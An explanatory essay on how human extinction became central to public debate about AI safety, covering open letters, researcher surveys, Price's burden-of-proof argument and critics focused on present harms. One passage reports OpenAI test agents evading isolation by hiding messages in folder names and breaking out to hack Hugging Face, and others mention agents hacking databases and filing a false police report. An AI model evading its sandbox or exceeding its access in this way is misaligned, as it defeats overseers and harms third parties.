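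Such a story would still have left out most of the document. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, was pleased to find its subject among the research questions but disappointed that so few journalists had reviewed the document seriously. The institute seems to have minded the coverage less than Krakovna did. Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, proudly reported that media around the world had featured the letter, and listed the BBC, CNET and Popular Science without describing what they had printed. More than 4,000 people had signed by 18 January. The headlines may well have helped, though some of those people had presumably read coverage that made the letter sound more alarming than it was.

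### Galanos and the "expanding experts"

Sociologists later examined Sofge's complaint about Musk and Hawking. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2018) gives a chronology of public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018 and traces their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States.

Sociologists of expertise had mostly studied how scientists relate to the public and whether lay people can be experts too. Vassilis Galanos looked instead at scientists who use the prestige they have earned in their own field to become spokesmen for another, and called them "expanding experts". Hawking is the clearest case. The public respected his knowledge of black holes, and that respect gave weight to his opinions about artificial intelligence.

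In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, Galanos (2023) traces a path that starts with Bostrom's book and with statements by Hawking, Musk, Tegmark and Microsoft founder Bill Gates, which newspapers repeated. In 2016 Hawking said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and Galanos notes that proposals from that year for regulating AI and robots often cited him. People who built AI systems were largely absent from these proposals, and Galanos concluded that governments should bring them in.

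Two years later Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, published an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that human society was unprepared for AI. Etzioni asked on Twitter whether Kissinger would like to hear his thoughts on the Vietnam War, and the joke spread among AI researchers. According to the thesis, the essay itself reached the American defence secretary and the First Minister of Scotland.

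Galanos has good evidence of who was speaking but weaker evidence of what difference it made. A law-maker who cites Hawking might have wanted to regulate AI anyway, since in those same years computers became much better at recognising pictures and a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. McCombs and Shaw had the same difficulty in their Chapel Hill study, because voters there might have cared about the Vietnam War regardless of how much the press covered it.

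The absence of AI experts was partly the newspapers' doing. In 2014 Hawking published an article in *The Independent* with Russell, Tegmark and another physicist, and the headline named only Hawking, although Russell had written the textbook on AI. The absence was also partly the experts' own choice. LeCun's explanation, quoted in the thesis, was that serious scientists avoid speculating about the future to protect their credibility. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist, was among the few who answered back. He thought it made no sense to regulate AI for fear of an existential threat that nobody could foresee.

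The governments' response does not look much like panic about extinction. By the time Galanos finished the thesis in 2022, governments had come to treat AI as a narrow technical field with little connection to the old dream of a thinking machine. If the famous men influenced policy, they seem to have done so by putting AI on the agenda, though officials then mostly approached it differently.

### 2023: the researchers sign

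OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, which let people form an opinion of AI by talking to it. The following March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The dangers it listed included AI-written propaganda, the automation of jobs, human obsolescence and loss of control over civilisation. Fortune (2023) reported 1,100 early signatories, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 30,000, but no major laboratory paused.

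In early May Hinton left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was harder to dismiss than Hawking or Musk. In 1986 he had helped to develop backpropagation, a way of correcting a neural network by working out how much each connection contributed to a mistake and adjusting them all slightly. In 2012 he and two students used it to win an image-recognition contest, which set off the boom that followed. He had not always called this work AI. Galanos points out that the 1986 paper doesn't use the term, and explains in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* that specialists in neural networks had avoided it because of quarrels within the field and a fear of raising false hopes. By 2023 newspapers were calling Hinton a godfather of AI.

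A one-sentence statement published on 30 May said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI; Hinton and Bengio, then the two most-cited computer scientists in the world; and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* also lists a California congressman and a former president of Estonia.

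In 2015 the press had reported a letter as a warning about the end of humanity, though the letter didn't mention it. This time the statement itself used the word "extinction", and people who built AI systems had signed it. The Center for AI Safety published the statement, so anyone who learned the phrase "AI safety" from that week's news would reasonably have concluded that it meant preventing extinction.

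The sentence is still cautious, in that it gives no probability, date, or explanation of how AI would kill anyone. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it. It does not mention superintelligence, so it also suited people who mainly feared engineered diseases.

Galanos's account therefore fits 2023 poorly. An expanding expert speaks outside the field that made him famous, but Hinton and Bengio were speaking about their own. The March letter fits his account better, since Musk and Wozniak were among its best-known signatories, but Bengio and Russell also signed it. Experts of the kind Galanos had wanted in the discussion were now leading it, and that November a few of them joined ministers at a summit at Bletchley Park.

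Galanos has since turned to Hinton, and treats his new role as a commentator on existential risk as part of how the idea took hold. Galanos has a point. Predicting what a society full of neural networks will do takes knowledge of economics, politics and war as well as of how to train them. But nobody has established expertise in the behaviour of a superintelligence, because none existed to study. The people who understood the closest existing technology seem a better choice of commentator than a cosmologist. The heads of the companies are a different case, since they understood the technology but were also selling it.

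Other experts disagreed in public. Fortune described Hinton and Bengio as two of AI's three "godfathers", and the third, LeCun, thought the fear of extinction was absurd. In July the same magazine reported on a group of experts who played down what it called the nightmare scenario of "evil robot overlords" and wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards for AI jobs. The University of Washington had announced law professor Ryan Calo's support for the 2015 letter in *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), but he became a critic of the extinction story. The mild 2015 letter had united people like him with Yudkowsky, but they had to choose sides over the 2023 statement.

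### 2025 and 2026: from a pause to a ban

In 2013 MIRI had taken a vague name so that respectable researchers would not be embarrassed to work there. In September 2025 its founder, Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They meant literally that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will die. MIRI had come to believe that continued progress in AI would probably lead to extinction, and had turned from mathematics to government policy and persuading the public, for which a vague name was not much use.

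In October the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support. The second condition is new, and gives the public a veto over a decision that in 2015 seemed to belong to researchers. Over ten years the institute had gone from recommending more research to calling for a six-month pause, and then for a ban with no fixed end. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and the number of signatures has passed 134,000.

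Campaigners also went to politicians directly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a group called ControlAI was active in Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States, where members of both parties had just introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. One supporter in London wanted the government to formally recognise superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security.

That month the campaigners got a new example. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could break into computers. The test had 898 problems, 198 of which no model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to be cut off from each other and from the open internet. Some of them, stuck on a hard problem, began looking for ways around the test. On 8 July one found that it could leave messages for the others in the names of folders in a shared store of software. Some then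 got out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These details come from a Chinese magazine article, 笛苇 (2026), *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师* (roughly, "'Pulling the plug won't help': AI scares engineers away").

The article explains the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, the fault that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with a robot covering up a mess. The agents were trying to get a better score and showed no sign of wanting to harm anybody. The incident was a nearly ideal example for people who think that small accidents and the end of the world have the same cause. A sceptic could reply that the break-in was unsurprising because the agents had been trained to break into computers.

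On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they were not saying so as a marketing trick. The post drew 170 million views in about a week. An hour after it appeared, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Four days later Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, called a 10% risk of everyone dying unacceptable.

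Coxon had been almost unknown to the public, so he couldn't draw on fame from another field. He also left Anthropic after four months, and employees there have to stay for six before they begin to receive shares. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was helping the company sell anything, though it doesn't make him right about extinction.

The warnings soon appeared in a lawsuit. On 12 November four non-profit groups sued under California's law against unfair business practices, asking a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint quotes the companies' own executives on the dangers and lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence. No court has ruled on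 the claims.

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups. One of them, Public Citizen, has campaigned for decades on issues such as dangerous products. The plaintiffs write that no other industry may regard its own unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all", which treats extinction as an extreme case of a familiar offence. Their legal claim uses the broad sense of safety, which covers everything from a broken vase to human extinction.

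The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the smaller dangers. Its opening paragraph is about July's escape and later incidents, in which AI agents allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The headlines were also restrained. Swenson's mentions "catastrophic" risks, and CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) is about control. The plaintiffs' own announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), names bioweapons and cyberattacks in the rest of its title. None of the three mentions the end of mankind, though it was part of the story. In 2015 headline writers had added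 it to a letter that didn't mention it. Three headlines prove little about the news in general, which would take a count of many more. But by late 2026 reporters could write alarming stories about AI from events that had already been reported, without relying on predictions.

Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks when Anthropic's researchers gave their warnings in September, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unintended goals and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, but the essay's idea is very close to Good's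 in 1965.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. It may express only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for a slowdown. Four days later, Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping, whom he had just met in Shenzhen, had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short official record of the meeting adds little about what the guardrails would be.

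## The case that extinction risk is a safety question and deserved the headlines

Those who put extinction under AI safety say the field should cover both everyday harms and rare catastrophes, as safety work does elsewhere. A safety officer at a nuclear power station worries about people slipping on wet floors, which happens every year, and also about a meltdown, which hardly ever happens. Engineers define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and by that definition a machine that might kill everyone is clearly unsafe.

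They also think the public should hear about the danger before experts agree on how likely it is, because nobody can opt out of human extinction the way a passenger who distrusts an airline can take the train. Newspapers already treat some dangers this way. In February 2025, astronomers briefly put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3%. It could have wrecked a city at most, but it made news around the world.

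The astronomers, however, had calculated their 3% from the asteroid's measured path, and a few more nights of measurement reduced it to almost nothing. Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence that way, so people who hold this view need a reason to take seriously a danger whose probability can't be measured.

### Price's low bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) starts from a rule that he thinks holds in every hazardous pursuit "from aviation to zoo keeping": the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He had noticed that even well-qualified people forget this rule, so he wanted a slogan for it as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

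Price then argues, following the philosopher Heather Douglas, that the evidence we demand should depend on what happens if we are wrong. An emergency room examines many people whose chest pains turn out to be harmless, because sending one heart attack patient home would be much worse. A criminal court errs in the other direction, letting some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person would be worse. With AI, worrying needlessly would waste money and attention, while wrongly dismissing the danger could lead to human extinction. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who want to dismiss the danger. They have to show that it is extremely unlikely, while their opponents only have to show that this is in doubt.

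He uses commercial aviation to estimate how low the risk of extinction would have to be to be acceptable. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight, which he suggests as a very crude upper limit for a technology that threatens the species. It is crude partly because it isn't clear whether the equivalent of one flight would be one new model, one year of research or the whole history of AI.

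This is why Price thinks the critics set the bar too high. His main target is an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. He argues that, even if the editors were right about AI, they could not have been as certain as the stakes required when leading scientists in the field disagreed with them. Experts who reject the danger must also ask how likely they are to be mistaken. By the aviation standard, someone who is 99% sure that AI won't kill everyone is still accepting a risk 100,000 times too high.

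Price's second case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986 because elastic seals called O-rings failed after a cold night. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned managers about them six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, five of the engineers argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch. Their managers agreed at first. Then a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died.

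The case shows a misplaced burden of proof. The engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe. It also shows that rough estimates can be useful. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large trials to go on, but their estimate was far closer to the shuttles' eventual record of two lost in 135 flights.

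Price admits that the two cases differ. The Thiokol engineers knew their own seals, whereas nobody has built the machine that worries AI researchers. NASA also had committees to weigh such warnings. AI had nothing comparable when he was writing, so he thought that journals and other influential voices had to take on some of that responsibility. The case for the headlines depends on this claim, because the rest of his argument supports only research and precautions. The claim is weaker now that several governments have institutes for testing AI models.

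Price doesn't discuss two further differences. People remember *Challenger* because the engineers were right, and they seldom write about warnings that came to nothing. Delaying the launch would also have done little harm, since NASA only had to wait for a warmer morning. Slowing AI down, however, might postpone medicines that would save lives.

### A small sum and its weak points

Suppose that over the next ten years faulty AI in hospitals and cars is certain to kill 10,000 people, and that there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI will kill all eight billion of us. The expected loss, which is the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, is 10,000 for the faulty systems and 80,000 for extinction, so extinction is eight times as serious by this measure. It remains the greater expected loss as long as its probability is above 1 in 800,000. Many who worry about extinction would also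 count the people who might have lived later, but the argument holds even if we count only people alive today.

The 1 in 100,000 is invented, however. If it were 1 in 10 million, the expected loss from extinction would be 800 deaths, and the hospitals and cars would take priority. Shendruk (2026) makes this complaint in *Stop trusting the extinction math* about "p(doom)", the AI industry's name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Responding to a figure of more than 10% from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, she objects that such a number sounds scientific and gives authority to a claim that has no data behind it.

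Price replies that nobody can avoid guessing, because the decision to go ahead with AI also depends on a guess that the risk is low. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for proper statistics, but it doesn't give us a way to choose a guess, and the result in the example depends entirely on which one we use.

The sum also leaves out how much anyone can reduce either danger. Better testing might halve the deaths in hospitals and on the roads, saving 5,000 people. A programme against extinction saves people only if it makes extinction less likely, and it would be very hard to tell whether it had.

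The same case could be made for other dangers. Somebody might say there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a physics experiment will destroy the Earth, or that aliens will answer our radio signals by attacking us. Each of these also comes to 80,000 expected deaths, and no newspaper could put them all on the front page. Some remote possibilities are even reasons to hurry, since there is presumably a small chance that a superintelligence would save humanity from a plague. Philosophers have a story about this kind of reasoning, called Pascal's mugging. A stranger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can always promise a fortune large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

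Price thinks this worry is reasonable in general and says that any practical answer has to rely on expert judgement. But he denies that it applies to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". If he is right, the case hardly needs a special rule for remote dangers, because people would worry about a 5% chance of extinction without one. But it still depends on experts believing such numbers and having some basis for them.

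### What AI researchers say

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Its latest results published in full are in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which appeared in a journal in 2025 but describes a survey from October 2023. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 2,778 people, or 15%, took part.

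Nearly everyone answered the first question below and one of the other three, chosen at random. "Extinction" in those three is short for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What researchers estimated the probability of | Answers | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
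| Future AI advances causing extinction | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

These numbers are far from tiny, as Price said, but they are rough. Losing control of AI is only one way it might cause extinction, so the third probability can't really be higher than the second, yet its median answer was twice as high. Katja Grace, who led the survey, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. She also says that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests it is a small part. A headline saying that scientists see a 5% chance of human extinction therefore overstates their answers.

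Other researchers object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions presupposed existential risk. Respondents were free to answer 0%, though the questions may still have suggested the idea to them. Worried people may also have been more likely to take part. Grace checked this by looking only at respondents who had thought little or not at all about machines smarter than humans, and their median estimate was also 5%.

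That is good evidence that campaigners didn't inflate the figure. But people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else, so 5% may just be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace doubts this, since someone who meant one in a million would more naturally have written 0% or 1%. But she also cites a study in which people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower. She points out that this has been seen only once.

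The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. Before it began, they answered a version of the second question in the table, and their median fell between 40% and 60%. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, gave much lower estimates. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for AI experts. This disagreement would hardly matter to Price, because even 0.38% is 38,000 times his aviation limit.

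The results of a newer survey seem to differ. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. They argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied scientists' opinions are, so they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. In a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The sample is large but may not be very representative, since it includes only about 4% of the people invited.

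The two surveys are compatible, because researchers can worry more about other harms and still think extinction likely enough to guard against. Even in the AI Impacts survey, researchers were most concerned about false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern. Price's argument depends only on the probabilities, because it is about which dangers we may ignore. But anyone who says that extinction deserved to be the *main* story about AI has to explain why so few AI researchers would have chosen it.

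The AI Impacts survey gives this camp some support on the word "safety". It defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, whatever they were, and 70% of the researchers surveyed wanted society to give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Half of the respondents saw bias listed among the examples of such research and half didn't, but broadening the term in this way made no difference to their answers.

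Many researchers don't know the arguments they are being asked about. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who work on AI. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so some must have agreed with both. The survey also found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and it explains why Bostrom's paperclip machine stops people from interfering. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, one of the five problems in the Google paper about the cleaning robot, and of 33% for the alignment problem itself.

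The people who knew least about these ideas were also the least worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. That may be true, but people who already fear superintelligence also have more reason to read about it. Field also gave participants a short text, in some cases one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and it had no clear effect on their opinions. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, one would expect the reading to have changed opinions a little more, though people can't learn much in five minutes.

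The two large surveys of researchers date from 2023 and 2024, which makes them old by the standards of AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The questions were different, so the comparison is only a rough sign of how opinion has moved.

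People inside the companies have become more outspoken too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond our ability to understand or control it. In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", in a video described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These people chose to speak, so their statements don't show what their colleagues think. But July's break-in by OpenAI's agents had already made it harder to call the danger purely hypothetical.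 It also led OpenAI to pause parts of its work on its most advanced models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### An alarm without a coalition

Some who share the fear of extinction think their own side handled the issue badly. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, argues that a small technical community sounded the alarm before building a coalition that ordinary people ("normies") would want to join.

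For years that community had worked through long blog posts and private meetings with officials and executives, because its members feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. The fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's bestseller helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But this approach left them with few allies. At most a couple of hundred protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, nearly all of them white and most of them men. In an earlier survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, the main complaints about their field were that it was too insular and its arguments too theoretical.

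On 10 April someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk from AI. Transformer suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because people had been given a reason to be terrified but no political outlet for their fear. One attack is weak evidence for that. The article also points out that climate campaigners have talked about the end of civilisation for decades without a wave of violence against oil executives, though it attributes this partly to the outlet their movement gave people.

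The practical criticism is more convincing. Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the campaign group Humans First, says that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will bring out crowds, but extinction will not. He traces those four concerns to a few billionaires having enormous power and nobody to restrain them. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, also wants to take "side roads to get to the destination". Sherman's own plain speaking has caused him trouble. The Center for AI Safety parted with him about two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the remark.

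By 2026 some of the insiders had changed their approach. Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders in February, and November's lawsuit against the AI companies listed extinction alongside more familiar consumer complaints, much as McCoy recommends. Such an alliance may not have been possible before ChatGPT, when few people had any grievance against AI.

The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement is a mistake even now. He believes the field's main strengths are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could ruin both. He also worries that if "AI safety" comes to cover everybody's grievances, politicians will pass laws on child safety and data centres and leave out extinction. Researchers in AI ethics had for years made the reverse complaint, that extinction pushed everything else aside.

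## The case that the extinction story drowns out people harmed now

By October 2016, Ryan Calo, a law professor who had supported the mild open letter of 2015, was complaining that fears about the future of AI distracted researchers from systems already in use. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate for several years, above all the idea of a highly intelligent machine ruling or destroying humanity. Meanwhile, hospitals, courts, banks and employers had begun to rely on AI, and there was no agreed way to measure its effects on people over time.

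Calo and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, had just helped to organise four workshops on AI with the White House. Conn, who watched four White House symposia that year, had the opposite complaint, that speakers would discuss only short-term issues. Both may be right, because Conn was describing the experts at the symposia, while Crawford and Calo were describing the debate outside them.

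Other critics have since complained about who profits from the fear of extinction and who gets to define the danger. These arguments are independent, and some have better evidence than others.

### Limited attention and money

One of Crawford and Calo's examples came from Chicago, where the police used software to pick out the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A 2016 study found that the software made the police more likely to target certain people, but that crime did not fall. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to ask where the police data had come from, what the neighbourhood thought of it, and whether the police used similar software to find officers likely to commit misconduct. They also wanted governments, foundations and companies to pay for much more of this work, which needs lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists as well as programmers.

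The complaint appeared in *Nature* again in June 2023, a month after the one-sentence statement on extinction, in the editorial that Price later attacked. Under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", the editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) that they had dismissed the risk "pretty summarily, without engagement". This dismissal weakens their argument, because how much attention a danger deserves usually depends on how likely it is.

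In a 2023 essay republished by The Wire Science, Calo agreed that people can in theory worry about both extinction and the harms happening now, but wrote that "in practice, money and attention are finite". He also pointed out that the signatories of the extinction statement had asked for extinction risk to be a "priority", which means putting something else second.

That year the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued that talk of human extinction was distracting people from harm AI was already doing. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, their article in Scientific American, lists wrongful arrests, fake pornography, software that helps employers underpay their workers, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They thought the distraction had reached the White House,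 where AI executives met President Biden that summer and made voluntary promises. Bender and Hanna called the promises "toothless" and thought they hinted at an apocalypse instead of dealing with these harms.

### How software passed over sick patients

A case from health care shows what the critics think is being neglected. Many American hospitals offer extra help to patients with complicated illnesses, such as a nurse who keeps track of their treatment. Some hospitals chose these patients using commercial software that gave each person a score. The score was meant to identify the people who most needed care, but need is hard to measure, so the software predicted how much each person's treatment would cost.

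The American health system had long spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were just as ill. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One has seen specialists all year, at a cost of $12,000. The other has struggled to get appointments, and their care has cost $7,000. Even without any data on race, software that ranks people by cost will put the first patient ahead, and so give more care to the person who was already getting more.

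Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in *Science* in 2019, calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those offered extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Nobody had intended the bias, and patients who never heard from a nurse couldn't have known that software was the reason. Finding out took researchers with access to hospital records. Probably the best reason to worry about scarce attention is that a harm like this can go on for years unless somebody pays people to look for it, whereas a superintelligence's attack on humanity would be hard to miss.

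Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped write the one-sentence statement and collect its signatures, use the same case to answer the critics in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argue that present harms and extinction share root causes. In their view, one cause is that designers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. The hospital software pursued a stand-in for the real goal, like Wiener's bottle factory or the office-cleaning robot. Another cause is that companies compete to release systems quickly and seldom answer for the results.

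Brauner and Chan therefore propose remedies they think would help with both. Independent auditors would inspect AI companies' work, people would oversee critical decisions, and companies would spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safer and studying its social effects. They compare this to climate policy, which has to deal with today's air pollution and the weather of future decades.

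The comparison works better for some remedies than for others. An auditor might well have caught the problem in the hospital software. Brauner and Chan also want governments to monitor large uses of computing power, but that wouldn't have caught it, because predicting medical bills takes very little computing power. The makers could also fix the software fairly simply, by training it to predict illness as well as cost, and they didn't need a theory of superintelligence to think of that. Brauner and Chan accept that work on the two problems sometimes differs.

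Some researchers from the two sides have tried to work together. A November 2023 meeting at Stanford, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability. A joint plan for further work, the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, describes "significant overlap" in what the two sides want from AI. That is encouraging, but the people who agreed to write a joint plan probably disagreed less than others in their fields.

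Whether the two concerns compete also depends on whether attention or money is at stake. Newspaper readers can worry about several things at once, and *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments that found no sign that extinction headlines distracted people from present harms. But a funder can't spend the same grant money on both subjects.

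### Fear as advertising

In his 2023 essay, Calo asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". He thought most of the signatories were sincere, and counted some of them as friends and mentors, but he saw two ways AI companies could gain from the warnings.

Addressing a distant threat costs little. Calo guessed that action against extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers", and donations to friendly computer science labs. Correcting biased systems or compensating people who lose their jobs would cost far more. Investors had also recently rewarded technology companies for laying off ethics and privacy staff.

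The warnings also make the product sound impressive. Calo wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing". A business may assume that AI powerful enough to end the human race can also handle its accounts, and worry about falling behind without it. Governments may reason the same way and be lenient with their own companies for fear of losing to China.

This charge came back after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. On 16 September alone, three writers with very different politics published versions of it:

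- Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued in a socialist magazine that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and needs enormous investment.
- The technology critic Paris Marx agreed that such predictions impress investors. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, held that the greater threat was the damage AI companies do to the environment.
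- The Fox News columnist David Marcus was more worried about addiction to social media and the American law that shields internet platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Marcus (2026), in *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems*, also mentions biased algorithms.

The socialist magazine and the conservative columnist both argued that the public was being distracted, though they wouldn't have agreed on everything it should focus on instead. The following month, Serazio (2026) made the same point to business readers in the Fortune article *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

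A related complaint is that stories about all-powerful machines let companies escape blame, because nobody is responsible for building a machine if it is bound to arrive whatever anyone does. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

A scandal in the Netherlands shows why it matters who gets blamed. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system to decide which families might be cheating on their benefits. As Brauner and Chan recount, it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, demanded large sums back, and pushed them into poverty. Officials had replaced human judgement with the system for efficiency. People could identify those officials, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. "AI ruins thousands of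 families" would have been a less useful description because it leaves out the officials' role.

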